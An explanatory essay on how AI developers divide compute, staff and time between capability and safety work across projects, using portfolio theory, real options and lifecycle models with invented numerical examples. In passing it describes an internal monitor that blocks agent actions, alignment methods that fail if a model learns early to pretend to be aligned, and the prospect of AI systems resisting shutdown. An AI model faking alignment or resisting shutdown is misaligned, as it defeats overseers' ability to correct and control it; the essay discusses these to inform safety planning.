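# How AI developers divide resources between capability and safety work across several projects

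## Resources, projects and kinds of safety work

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI systems, usually called frontier systems. Each company runs many projects at once and has to divide its computing capacity, staff, money and time between capability research, which makes AI systems able to do more, and safety work, which aims to make them less likely to cause harm. Safety work covers alignment (getting a system to pursue what its developers intend), evaluation, monitoring, safeguards against misuse, and security.

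Investors and research managers face similar decisions, so finance theory may offer guidance. Whether it fits depends on whether a company can move resources between projects, whether safety work on one project protects the others, and how quickly the company can expand safety work when it becomes less willing to run risks.

### What a company runs at the same time

Building a large model starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A company can put a lot of effort into one of these stages while making little progress on the other. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi points out that OpenAI's published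 measurements of how well its models predict text differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. He infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pre-training. The measurements also cover GPT-6.2 and an internal model beyond it, so more than one generation exists inside the company at any moment.

Besides the large runs, engineers do many smaller ones. They test ideas at small scale before committing to a final run, generate synthetic training data, and train models that the company never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of three companies' research and development spending on compute (the processing capacity of specialised chips) went to the final runs behind released models. The estimates were 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% for the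 smaller Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The error bars are wide, but in all three cases most of the spending went to other work.

AI developers also use compute to run their products. Running a finished model to answer requests is called inference, and a company does it for several models together. When Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, assessed whether GPT-5 had paid for itself, it had to treat the model as part of a bundle with GPT-5.1, GPT-4o, the ChatGPT service and the interface for outside programmers. It estimated that inference compute for the bundle cost $4 billion between August and December 2025. Companies also run models for their own staff. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) lists external inference, internal inference, monitoring and R&D as separate types of workload.

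A company can technically train several models at once. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, and a million would be enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4.

### What the projects compete for

Compute is the resource most visible to outsiders. Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that it runs compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Of this, $2.38 billion went to serving customers and, by the outlet's estimate, at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split. Epoch AI estimates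 that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference.

Compute in a shared pool is mostly fungible, meaning that a company can move it from one use to another with little loss, but there are exceptions. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* describes a data centre of more than 220,000 chips that Anthropic leased to serve customers. Its mixture of chip types reportedly made it unsuitable for training. Small safety experiments could probably run on such a cluster, but a large training run would run poorly or not at all.

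Money constrains Anthropic less than compute does in 2026. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* notes that the company held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June. Meanwhile, its chief compute officer, Tom Brown, called compute "very clearly the bottleneck for all of our progress", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*. Companies order capacity years ahead. About 80% of Anthropic's planned infrastructure spending of at least $518 billion is non-cancelable or payable regardless of use, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Anthropic can buy extra compute at short notice, but usually at a higher price per unit.

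So a safety team with a bigger budget cannot count on getting more chips next month. In the short run, its extra compute mostly has to be taken from other uses. If it is taken from serving customers, the company gives up revenue. The filing shows $16.29 billion of revenue against $2.38 billion of serving costs, or roughly $6.80 for each dollar spent on serving. The next dollar of serving compute would probably earn less than this average, but the loss is still large when customers want more than the company can supply.

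Technical staff are harder to reassign quickly than chips, because a specialist in training infrastructure needs time to retrain as an alignment researcher. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in total at the end of September 2026. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) treats a safety team's headcount, compute and data budget together as one factor in whether an organisation operates safely. This is sensible, since researchers without compute cannot run many experiments. Labour and compute are also becoming harder to separate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. AI agents that do safety research use the same chips as everything else, so if they do the work well, a shortage of safety researchers may partly become a shortage of compute.

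Calendar time matters because competitors are also releasing models. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 partly because it faced market pressure and scaling up further would have taken longer. Safety tests before a release take up some of the same limited time. Management attention is harder to measure. The senior person who decides whether a worrying test result should delay a launch also makes decisions about products, hiring and chip contracts.

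### Safety work for one project, for several, and with side effects

Project-specific safety work protects one model or product. Before releasing Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic audited the model's behaviour over 3,200 test sessions. The findings describe Opus 5, so the next model needs its own audit. Some of the work can still carry over, since a team can reuse its test scripts.

Shared safety work lowers the risk of several projects at once. For example, Anthropic has a monitor that screens what AI agents do on its main internal platform, whatever project they are working on. Aditya Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 agents were working there at any one time in August 2026, and that the monitor screened every action before the agent carried it out. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or more than 21,000.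 Most of the work of building a monitor is done once, but running it takes compute that grows with the number of agents. A research method is a purer example of shared work. Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss anomaly detection, the automatic recognition of unusual inputs or behaviour, which many different systems can use.

Shared safety work can prevent more harm than project-specific work even if it helps each project less. Suppose one unit of project-specific work lowers the chance of a severe failure in one project by *a*, and one unit of shared work lowers it by *b* in each of *n* projects. If the failures would be equally bad and the chances are small, the shared work prevents more expected harm whenever *n* × *b* is larger than *a*. With ten projects, *b* only has to be more than a tenth of *a*. Shared work compares less favorably if most of the danger comes from a single project.

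Some work has spillovers, meaning that safety work also advances capability or the reverse. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it in 2017 to teach systems goals that are hard to write down as a formula. OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT follow instructions, which greatly improved the product. It is hard to say how much of such work belongs in a safety budget. Soni reports that Anthropic, in its own accounts, counts compute as capability work when it advances safety and capability equally. Hendrycks and Mazeika care more about the net effect and want researchers to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities, because careless attempts to make AI safer can backfire.

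### The total, its division and its timing

Discussions of "how much a company spends on safety" often conflate three decisions: how much safety work to do in total, how to divide it, and when to do it. For example, a company might have a chatbot in service, a coding agent due for release in June, and a large model in pre-training. It gives safety work a total of 120 staff-months over the year. It assigns 60 of them to the coding agent, 20 to the chatbot and 40 to methods that all three projects can use, and it schedules 90 of the 120 before June.

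The company can change any one of these decisions without changing the others. It could double the total and put all the increase into the coding agent, so that the large model gains nothing. It could also keep the total fixed and move people from shared methods to pre-release testing, which would look to outsiders like a sudden increase in safety work. An observer who sees a safety team grow or close usually cannot tell which decision has changed.

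The timing of safety work matters as well as the total amount. If a company skips a month of testing before a release, it cannot fully make up for it later, because later testing protects only the customers who have not yet run into the problem. Shared research has a looser deadline, but it has to be ready before the models that need it, and an early result can serve every later project. This is one argument for front-loading, which means spending more of a safety budget early than late. However, researchers working early have only weaker models to study and may solve the wrong problem.

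### A share of what?

People often compare companies by their safety share, which is safety work as a fraction of some total. The share can't be interpreted unless they name the total. The invented company below employs 2,000 people and uses 1,000 units of compute a year, including 500 for serving customers and 100 for final training runs. Its safety work uses 40 units of compute and 90 people in every row.

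| Total | Size of total | Safety work | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute | 1,000 units | 40 units | 4% |
| Compute except serving customers | 500 units | 40 units | 8% |
| The same, without final training runs | 400 units | 40 units | 10% |
| All staff | 2,000 people | 90 people | 4.5% |
| Technical staff | 600 people | 90 people | 15% |

If customers' demand doubles and the company rents another 500 units to meet it, safety's share of all compute falls from 4% to 2.7%, even though safety researchers have as much compute as before and their share of research compute stays at 8%. Fast growth has the same effect on a larger scale. At the rate Josh You gives in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a safety team with a constant amount of compute would lose three quarters of its share every year.

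The numerator also depends on what counts as safety work. Suppose the company in the table spends another 20 units on work that advances both safety and capability. Counting those units as safety work raises safety's share of research compute from 8% to 12%.

The denominator of a safety share can also get lost when others report it. When Anthropic published a safety share in September 2026, Soni gave it as a fraction of the compute used for AI research, but Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote of the company's "computing resources", which most readers would take to include the chips that serve customers. Finke, in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, counted publications rather than compute.

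Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training very large models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). A developer could therefore devote a low share of its compute to safety and still have a fairly large safety staff. The share also depends on whether one counts dollars or calculations, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final training runs do, according to Denain and Wu. If safety experiments are like other experiments in this respect, their share of spending will be higher than their share of calculations.

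### Risk tolerance and thresholds

All of these decisions depend on a company's risk tolerance, the amount of risk it will accept in return for speed, revenue or other gains. The company could state this as a number, such as a hazard of at most one in a thousand per year, where hazard means the chance that a severe failure occurs in a given year if none has occurred yet. Engineers sometimes measure reliability in "nines". A system that works with probability *p* has *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three.

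The value of another nine of reliability depends on how it is measured. Going from two nines to three cuts the yearly chance of failure by 0.9 percentage points, from 1% to 0.1%, while the next nine cuts it by only 0.09. But each nine multiplies the expected time until failure by ten. Hendrycks and Mazeika use this second measure for catastrophes that would end humanity's prospects, and conclude that returns there do not diminish steeply. They accept that some level of reliability is good enough for ordinary risks. A company that thinks mostly about ordinary risks would stop funding more safety work sooner.

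The law does not set the split between capability and safety work either. Anthropic explains in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and a stated public benefit. The company therefore decides how much weight to give each.

The large developers' written policies mostly set capability thresholds. Anthropic sets them in its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI in its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind in its Frontier Safety Framework, all of which have gone through several versions. A threshold describes something dangerous that a model might be able to do, such as giving real help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon. The company tests its models for that ability. If a model has it, the framework calls for particular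 safeguards, typically before release and sometimes before further development.

This way of writing down risk tolerance affects when safety work has to be done. Suppose a model scores 100 on some capability scale and gains one point a month. A company with a smooth preference might do two units of safety work for every point above 90, so it starts at 20 units, adds two a month, and reaches 40 in month ten. A company with a threshold at 110 might do 20 units until the model reaches that score, and 40 afterward. It then has to add 20 units in a single month. If it can hire and train only enough people to add two units a month, and waits for the threshold before starting, it will take ten months to reach 40.

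Changes in risk tolerance also have different effects under the two rules. Under the smooth rule, a slightly more cautious company does slightly more safety work. Under the threshold rule, a company that grows more cautious in month five and lowers its threshold from 110 to 109 has nothing extra to do yet, but if it lowers the threshold to 105, it has to do all 20 units immediately.

Real thresholds are less clear-cut than this, because companies have to estimate whether a model has crossed them. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the company in late 2026 and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's Ajeya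 Cotra took this as a sign that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Because the range is so wide, careful people could disagree about whether the extra safety work is due now or next year.

A company can soften the jump by forecasting when a model will cross the threshold and preparing early. Otherwise it has to delay the model, take people and compute from other projects, or weaken the requirement. The think tank IFP proposes that crossing a threshold for automated AI research should lead to incentives to move compute and talent out of the risky activity and into applications or safety. Taking resources from other projects works best when those projects have some to spare. But several products often use the same underlying model, so they may cross a threshold in the same month and all need the same specialists.

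## Portfolio theory applied to several AI projects

An AI company whose products may all cross a danger threshold in the same month faces a problem familiar to investors, whose holdings can lose value together. *Portfolio Selection* (Markowitz, 1952) gave the standard mathematical treatment of this problem. It only partly fits AI projects, mainly because one project could cause a loss that no gain elsewhere would make up for.

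### Markowitz's model

Markowitz proposed that investors treat expected return as desirable and variance, the average squared deviation from the expected value, as undesirable. He first rejected the simpler rule of maximising expected return alone. Under that rule, an investor puts everything into the security with the highest expected return, and a diversified portfolio is never better. He argued that the rule must be wrong because diversification is both common and sensible.

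Suppose an investor puts a fraction Xᵢ of their money into security *i*. The fractions add up to one and none is negative. If μᵢ is the expected return on security *i*, the expected return on the portfolio is a weighted average:

E = X₁μ₁ + X₂μ₂ + … + Xₙμₙ

The variance also depends on how the returns move together:

V = the sum of XᵢXⱼσᵢⱼ over all pairs *i* and *j*

Here σᵢⱼ is the covariance of the two returns, the expected product of their deviations from their averages. It equals ρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ, where σᵢ and σⱼ are the standard deviations (the square roots of the variances) and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. When *i* and *j* are the same security, the covariance is that security's variance.

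For example, suppose an investor splits money equally between two shares with the same expected return and a standard deviation of 20% each. If their correlation is 1, the portfolio's standard deviation is also 20%. It falls to 17.3% at a correlation of 0.5 and to 14.1% at zero, while the expected return stays the same. The risk falls because one share sometimes does badly in a year when the other does fairly well.

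Adding shares reduces variance only up to a point. With *n* shares in equal amounts, each with variance σ² and each pair with correlation ρ, the formula becomes V = σ²/n + (1 − 1/n)ρσ². As *n* grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, but the second approaches ρσ². At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand shares leave a standard deviation of about 14%. Markowitz wrote that "Diversification cannot eliminate all variance". His example was a portfolio of sixty railway securities, which is less well diversified than one of the same size spread over railways, utilities, mining and manufacturing. Ten AI products built on the same underlying model are poorly diversified in much the same way.

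A portfolio is efficient if no other portfolio offers a higher expected return without more variance, or less variance without a lower expected return. The calculation produces a set of efficient portfolios, and the investor picks one according to how much variance they can tolerate. Risk tolerance matters only at this last step, so an investor who becomes more cautious moves to another portfolio in the set. An investor in shares can do this with a few trades, but an AI company may have to hire and train people first.

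Even in finance, most practitioners combine the model with rules of thumb or avoid it altogether, according to Palomar's *Portfolio Optimization*.

### How AI projects differ from shares

Markowitz's model assumes that an investor can hold any fraction of any security, but AI projects are harder to divide. A company can shrink a training run, but the resulting model will be weaker and may not serve its intended purpose. *AI Strategy* (2026), a paper on how firms should choose AI products, describes a similar problem with staff, in which two excellent projects need the same scarce team, so the firm funds only one of them, along with other projects that look weaker. Safety work is easier to divide because tests and experiments come in small pieces, though some of it still has a minimum size. A monitor, for example, can't block anything when it is only half built.

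Shares also have market prices, and Markowitz suggested taking averages and covariances from some past period as a first guess, then adjusting them by judgment. Applying his model to ten projects would require ten expected returns, ten variances and 45 covariances. A company has no price history for an AI model it has not released, and nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate their frequency. Markowitz deliberately did not model how investors form beliefs, but forming them is most of the difficulty for AI safety.

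A footnote in his paper gives another assumption, that expected returns do not depend on the particular investor's portfolio. Buying a few railway shares does not make the trains safer, but an AI company can lower the hazard of its own projects. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) includes this effect in an economic model in which a lab moves compute between safety and capability, and the safety knowledge it accumulates scales the hazard down. Such a company decides how dangerous its projects are as well as how many to run, so it makes more sense to treat safety work as something that reduces the risk of the other holdings than as another holding with its own return.

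Finally, a shareholder bears their own losses and cannot lose more than they paid, whereas the worst failures of an AI system would fall mostly on people outside the company. Suppose each unit of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining hazard. A company that cares only about its own losses keeps buying units as long as each one lowers its expected loss (the hazard multiplied by the loss it would bear) by more than the unit's price. If it would bear only a tenth of the total damage, it stops at a hazard ten times as high as if it bore all of it.

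### When one failure ends everything

Variance is a poor measure of catastrophic risk. A 1% chance of gaining 100 has exactly the same variance as a 1% chance of losing 100. More importantly, diversification works because gains on some holdings offset losses on others, and if a single failure destroys the company or does irreparable harm to the world, the success of the other projects offsets nothing. What matters then is the chance that no project fails. If the failures are independent and project *i* has hazard hᵢ, this is

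P(no catastrophe) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

Each additional project that could cause a catastrophe multiplies the chance of survival by a number below one. If ten projects each carry a 1% risk of catastrophe a year, the chance of survival is 90% over one year and 37% over ten. A company that goes from one such project to ten therefore raises its annual risk almost tenfold, whereas an investor who goes from one share to ten usually reduces their risk.

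Samuelson (1963), in *Risk and Uncertainty*, made a closely related point about bets. He offered his lunch companions a coin toss in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such tosses. The hundred tosses have an expected gain of $5,000 and a better than 99% chance of a profit, but could lose $10,000. Samuelson proved that people who maximise expected utility (the average value to them of the possible outcomes) cannot rationally accept the series if they would refuse a single toss at every level of wealth they might reach along the way. They would refuse the last toss whatever had happened before it. Knowing that, they would refuse the one before, and so on back to the start.

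Insurance is consistent with this, even though insurers seem to become safer by taking on thousands of risks. Samuelson argued that an insurer that doubles the number of ships it covers also doubles its largest possible loss. The risk to each owner falls because there are more owners, each with a smaller share of every ship. An AI company can spread its financial losses this way by selling stock, but it cannot spread physical harm this way. If a project could cause a catastrophe, splitting it into ten smaller projects helps only if each could cause no more than a tenth of the damage.

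Economists have since found exceptions to Samuelson's argument. *Adding Risks* (Ross, 1999) showed that accepting a long series of good bets is consistent with expected utility and quite common, and *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion* (Whelan, 2024) notes that others found similar cases. But Samuelson himself had warned that his theorem might not hold for people who would take the single bet if they were richer, as long as the penalty for losses at the bottom did not become infinite. An unrecoverable catastrophe comes close to that infinite penalty. He also described somebody at the edge of subsistence, who seems a better model for catastrophic risk than the colleague at lunch. That person would refuse any series of bets that might lose money, however long the series and however small the chance of loss.

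The effect of correlation is less obvious here than in Markowitz's model. Suppose three projects each have a hazard of 5%. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 14.3%. If only a single shared flaw can cause failure, all three fail or none does, and the chance is 5%. *Lecture 12*, by Huseby and Dahl, gives the general result from reliability theory for parts whose lifetimes are positively associated, which roughly means that they tend to be long or short together. A system that needs all of its parts is at least as reliable as the formula for independent parts implies, while a system that needs only one working part is at most as reliable as that formula implies.

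If each project's own risk stays the same, a flaw shared by several projects does not make a first catastrophe more likely. But a shared flaw can raise those risks, because a training method that conceals dangerous behaviour endangers every project built on it, including some that would otherwise have been safe. It also weakens backups. Three independent safeguards that each miss 5% of dangerous actions would together let through one in 8,000, but if all three miss the same actions, they let through one in 20.

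### Correlated safeguards and risk budgets

The lesson of the sixty railways therefore applies more directly to a company's safeguards than to its products. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined seven alignment techniques and asked which of seven general conditions could make each one fail. They start by noting that ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but once in ten cases if their failures were perfectly correlated.

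The cheap techniques share many weaknesses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a variant in which an AI system supplies the feedback, and a method in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model are all vulnerable to five of the seven conditions. These include a model learning early in training to pretend to be aligned, and answers being hardly easier to judge than to produce. Two more unusual approaches had fewer weaknesses. In one, developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals. In the other, people break hard tasks into pieces for weaker AI systems and train a stronger system on the results. Both would be expensive or greatly reduce performance, and Dung and Mai doubt that private companies would accept this. They call their analysis exploratory. It relies on reasoning about each technique rather than measured failure rates, so it can identify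 likely overlaps but cannot supply the correlations that Markowitz's formula requires.

They conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique whose failures are less correlated with those of the others, even if it fails more often. If two safeguards fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and their failures have correlation ρ, both fail with probability p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)). For example, suppose the existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. Adding another that also fails 10% of the time, with a correlation of 0.3, gives a joint failure rate of 3.7%, while adding an independent one that fails 20% of the time gives 2%.

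Risk budgeting also applies to AI projects. An investor can write Markowitz's variance as a sum over holdings, where each term is the fraction of the portfolio in that holding times the covariance of its return with the return on the whole portfolio. If a portfolio holds equal amounts of two shares with standard deviations of 20% and 10% and a correlation of 0.5, the more volatile share takes half the money but contributes 71% of the variance. A risk budget limits each holding's contribution, so the investor sees how the risk is divided as well as the money.

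The calculation is simpler for catastrophic failures. When hazards are small, the chance that at least one project fails is close to the sum of the hazards. A company could set the total hazard it will tolerate and divide it among its projects. The best division depends on where safety work reduces hazard most. If one more staff-month would remove more hazard from the coding agent than from the chatbot, the company should move safety staff to the coding agent until the difference disappears or no safety staff remain on the chatbot. Economists call this equalising marginal returns, and it doesn't require market prices or variances.

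### An invented example with three projects

The numbers in this example are invented. A company runs projects A, B and C, with hazards of 0.08, 0.04 and 0.01 over the coming year, and has 20 units of safety work to allocate. The hazards add up to 0.13, slightly more than the 12.6% chance that at least one project fails if the failures are independent. The company wants to minimize this sum.

Spending *s* units of project-specific work on a project multiplies that project's hazard by exp(−0.1s). The first unit removes about 9.5% of the hazard, and ten units remove 63%. An equal split gives each project 6.67 units and multiplies every hazard by exp(−0.667), or 0.513. The total hazard falls from 0.13 to 0.13 × 0.513 = 0.067.

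The company can do better by equalising marginal returns. Adding resources to a project reduces its hazard at a rate of 0.1 times its remaining hazard per unit, so the next small amount should always go to the project with the most remaining hazard. A receives everything until its hazard falls to B's, and then the two split the remaining units equally. At the best split, 0.08 × exp(−0.1a) = 0.04 × exp(−0.1b), where *a* and *b* are the units for A and B. Taking logarithms gives a − b = 10 ln 2 = 6.9. Since *a* and *b* add up to 20, A gets 13.5 units and B gets 6.5, which leaves each with a hazard of 0.021. C gets nothing because its hazard is already lower, at 0.01. The total hazard across the three projects is 0.052.

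Suppose the company can also do shared safety work, which is half as strong per unit but applies to all three projects, so *x* units multiply every hazard by exp(−0.05*x*). If the company puts all 20 units into shared work, the total hazard is 0.13 × exp(−1) = 0.048, already lower than with the best project-specific split.

Combining work on A with shared work does slightly better still. One more unit of shared work cuts the total hazard by about 5%, and one more unit on A cuts A's hazard by about 10%. Work on A is therefore better as long as A accounts for more than half of the total, and it starts at 62%. The company should work on A until its hazard equals that of B and C combined, so that 0.08 × exp(−0.1a) = 0.05, which gives a = 10 ln 1.6 = 4.7. The remaining 15.3 units should go to shared work, which reduces all the hazards in proportion and so keeps A at half of the total. The total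 hazard is then 0.10 × exp(−0.05 × 15.3) = 0.0465.

| Allocation | A | B | C | Shared | Total hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety work | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.130 |
| Equal split | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 0 | 0.067 |
| Best project-specific split | 13.5 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.052 |
| All shared | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0.048 |
| Best mixture | 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 15.3 | 0.0465 |
| Best mixture for a total of 0.03 | 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 24.1 | 0.030 |

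The company then lowers the total hazard it will tolerate to 0.03. It leaves the work on A as it is and solves 0.10 × exp(−0.05x) = 0.03, which gives x = 20 ln(10/3) = 24.1. It needs 8.8 more units of shared work, which increases its total safety effort by 44%.

Shared research might be slow to expand. If the company has to keep it at 15.3 units and put all the extra effort into A and B, it needs 9.9 more units instead of 8.8. The difference is small because the existing shared work still protects every project. Without any shared work, the company would need 34.7 units in total to reach 0.03, compared with 28.8 for the best mixture.

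The example assumes that all the work takes effect immediately. If a shared method takes half the year to develop and provides no protection until it is finished, the all-shared plan leaves an average hazard of 0.089, much higher than the 0.052 from project-specific work that takes effect immediately. A delay of about 17 days would eliminate the shared plan's advantage. A longer horizon would favor the shared method more, because it could also protect next year's projects.

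It also assumes that the company knows how well each kind of work performs. If shared work were 46% as strong per unit as project-specific work, instead of 50%, the all-shared plan would do no better than the best project-specific split. The plan does worse if the shared method is equally likely to be useless or twice as strong as expected. The method's average strength is unchanged, but the expected total is then about 0.074, because in the bad case all three projects go unprotected together. The difference between 0.048 and 0.052 is too small to base a decision on, but the gap between an equal split and a split that follows the hazards would remain even if the estimates were fairly far off.

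The example also treats the list of projects as fixed, which may be its biggest omission. Cancelling A would cut the total from 0.13 to 0.05 with no safety work, nearly as large a reduction as the best use of all 20 units. Spending those 20 units on the remaining projects could then bring the total down to 0.015, well below the stricter limit. However, the example leaves out rivals. If a less careful competitor would build an equivalent of A as soon as the company dropped it, cancelling A would reduce the company's own hazard but might not reduce the world's. The company would also lose A's revenue, which might have paid for some of the safety work.

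### Options to stop and to expand

The company in the example makes all its decisions at the start. In practice, it would learn as it went and could cancel A in June if the tests went badly. Real options theory, also from finance, covers such choices. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to change an investment later, such as by stopping or expanding a project.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a project costs 10 to explore and another 100 to complete, and that the finished product is equally likely to be worth 180 or 40. A company that commits to both stages expects to break even, because the average value of 110 equals the total cost. If exploration reveals the product's value and the company can then stop, it completes the project only if the product is worth 180, and expects to gain 30. If managers stop only half the time when they should, the expected gain falls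 to 15.

A firm should be more willing to invest now if it can pull out later, and less willing if it can wait and invest later. *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1997) compares the ability to pull out to a put option (a right to sell) and the ability to invest later to a call option (a right to buy). Investing today uses up the call option, so the firm should demand a higher return before going ahead. The call option can be worth a lot. In McDonald and Siegel's (1986) simulations of irreversible projects, using reasonable parameter values, it was best to wait until the benefits were twice the costs.

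For AI companies, this is a better argument for delaying an irreversible release than for delaying safety work. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, cannot recall the copies, so waiting a few months for better tests keeps open the choice of whether to publish. Delaying safety work on a model already in service also keeps options open, but it leaves customers without the protection in the meantime.

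An option to stop a project is only worth something if the company would use it. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, argue that many corporate projects fail this test. The holder of a financial option watches a price that they cannot influence, and the contract usually has an expiry date. In a research project, the firm's own work changes the result, and a missed milestone never proves that more time and money would not have succeeded. The managers who run a project and the executives who oversee it also have different incentives, so they negotiate over when to quit. Adner and Levinthal conclude that real options need narrow aims and stopping criteria that the firm sets in advance. They admit that a firm that sticks to its criteria will abandon some projects that have failed at their original purpose but turned up something else of value.

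This is a serious problem for model development because, when a test shows worrying behaviour, the team can nearly always propose another round of training to fix it. A capability threshold set in advance looks like the kind of criterion Adner and Levinthal have in mind, but it loses much of its value if the company can rewrite it as a model approaches it. Suppose testing would detect three quarters of the failures behind project A's hazard of 0.08. The hazard falls to 0.02 if the company always stops after a bad result, but only to 0.05 if it stops half the time.

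A company needs to be able to expand safety work if its risk tolerance changes. It could train some of its engineers in safety research before it needs them there, or design its experiments so that safety teams can take over chips at short notice. Long-term chip contracts that it cannot cancel limit its ability to pull out, but it can still move the chips to safety work. Dung and Mai recommend keeping alignment methods in reserve for the same reason. For instance, if AI systems began to resist being shut down, developers would want another training method ready.

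The right size for the reserve depends on how quickly expansion gets more expensive. In one of Dixit and Pindyck's models, a firm cannot sell installed capacity, and the cost of adding more rises over time. The faster the cost rises, the less the firm gains by waiting, and in the limit it should invest as soon as the expected benefits cover the cost. The cost of hiring safety specialists could rise in the same way if they became scarce. If several companies found the same flaw in their models in the same month, they would all try to hire from the same few hundred people, and a company that had hired a year earlier would have paid much less.

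## Lifecycle investment models and the timing of safety work

Markowitz's model covers only a single period, so a company can't use it to decide whether to hire safety researchers a year before it needs them. Economists have extended the theory to a whole lifetime, mainly to work out how much people should invest in shares at each age. A common rule of thumb sets the percentage of savings in shares at 100 minus the investor's age. The lifecycle models support a similar plan for AI developers less than one might expect. Under that plan, a developer would favor capability research while its systems are weak and move resources to safety work as they grow stronger.

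### Why age alone makes no difference

Merton (1969), in *Lifetime Portfolio Selection under Uncertainty*, considered someone who lives off their investments and divides them between a risky asset, such as shares, and a safe one. At every moment the person chooses how much to spend and how to invest the rest. Under his assumptions, the best fraction to hold in the risky asset is

risky share = (expected excess return) / (risk aversion × variance)

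The excess return is how much more the risky asset earns than the safe one. Risk aversion is a number that is higher for people who demand more reward for taking the same percentage risk.

Suppose shares return 5 percentage points a year more than the safe asset on average, with a standard deviation of 20%, which makes the variance 0.04. An investor with a risk aversion of 2.5 should hold 0.05 / (2.5 × 0.04) = 50% in shares. If their risk aversion doubles to 5, they should hold 25%.

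Neither age nor wealth appears in the formula. Paul Samuelson, who had offered his colleagues the coin toss, proved the same result in a companion paper that divides time into separate periods. Merton traces the result to two assumptions: the investor feels the same about a 10% loss whether they are rich or poor, and past returns don't help predict future ones. Prices and wealth change over time, but neither gives the investor a reason to choose a different share. Someone with forty years to go faces the same choice forty times, so the longer horizon is no reason to take more risk.

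Keeping a constant fraction of a portfolio in shares still takes regular trading. If an investor has 50 in shares and 50 in another asset, and the shares lose 20%, they have 40 in shares out of a total of 90 and must buy another 5 to get back to half.

The result depends on the investor's attitude to losses. Merton also solved the problem for an investor who cares about the size of a loss in dollars, however rich they are. This investor keeps a fixed sum in stocks, so the fraction of their wealth in stocks falls as they get richer. An AI developer that did the same would cap its capability research at a fixed amount and put all further growth in its resources into safety. Merton thought this preference less plausible for investors, and AI companies have not grown this way so far.

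### Future wages

Most people also expect to earn wages. Merton (1971) added them to his model, and Bodie, Merton and Samuelson (1992), in *Labor Supply Flexibility and Portfolio Choice in a Life-Cycle Model*, took the idea further (their Samuelson is William, not Paul). Economists call the present value of future wages human capital. Nobody can sell it, but if the wages are safe, it works like a large bond that the worker already owns. The worker can therefore put more of their savings into shares. Choi, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Practical Finance*, give the formula as

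share of savings in shares = *a* × (1 + H/W)

where *a* is the share from Merton's 1969 formula, H is human capital and W is savings.

The investor from the earlier example, for whom *a* is 50%, starts with savings of 100 and future wages worth 100. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose they save all their wages and their investments do not grow.

| Stage | Savings | Future wages | Amount in shares | Share of savings | Same, if risk aversion doubles |
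|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early career | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 50% |
| Later career | 150 | 50 | 100 | 67% | 33% |
| No wages left | 200 | 0 | 100 | 50% | 25% |

The proportion of savings held in shares falls from 100% to 50%, as the advisers' rule would suggest, but the investor has not become more cautious. They always keep half of their total wealth in shares, and early on the other half is wages they have not yet earned.

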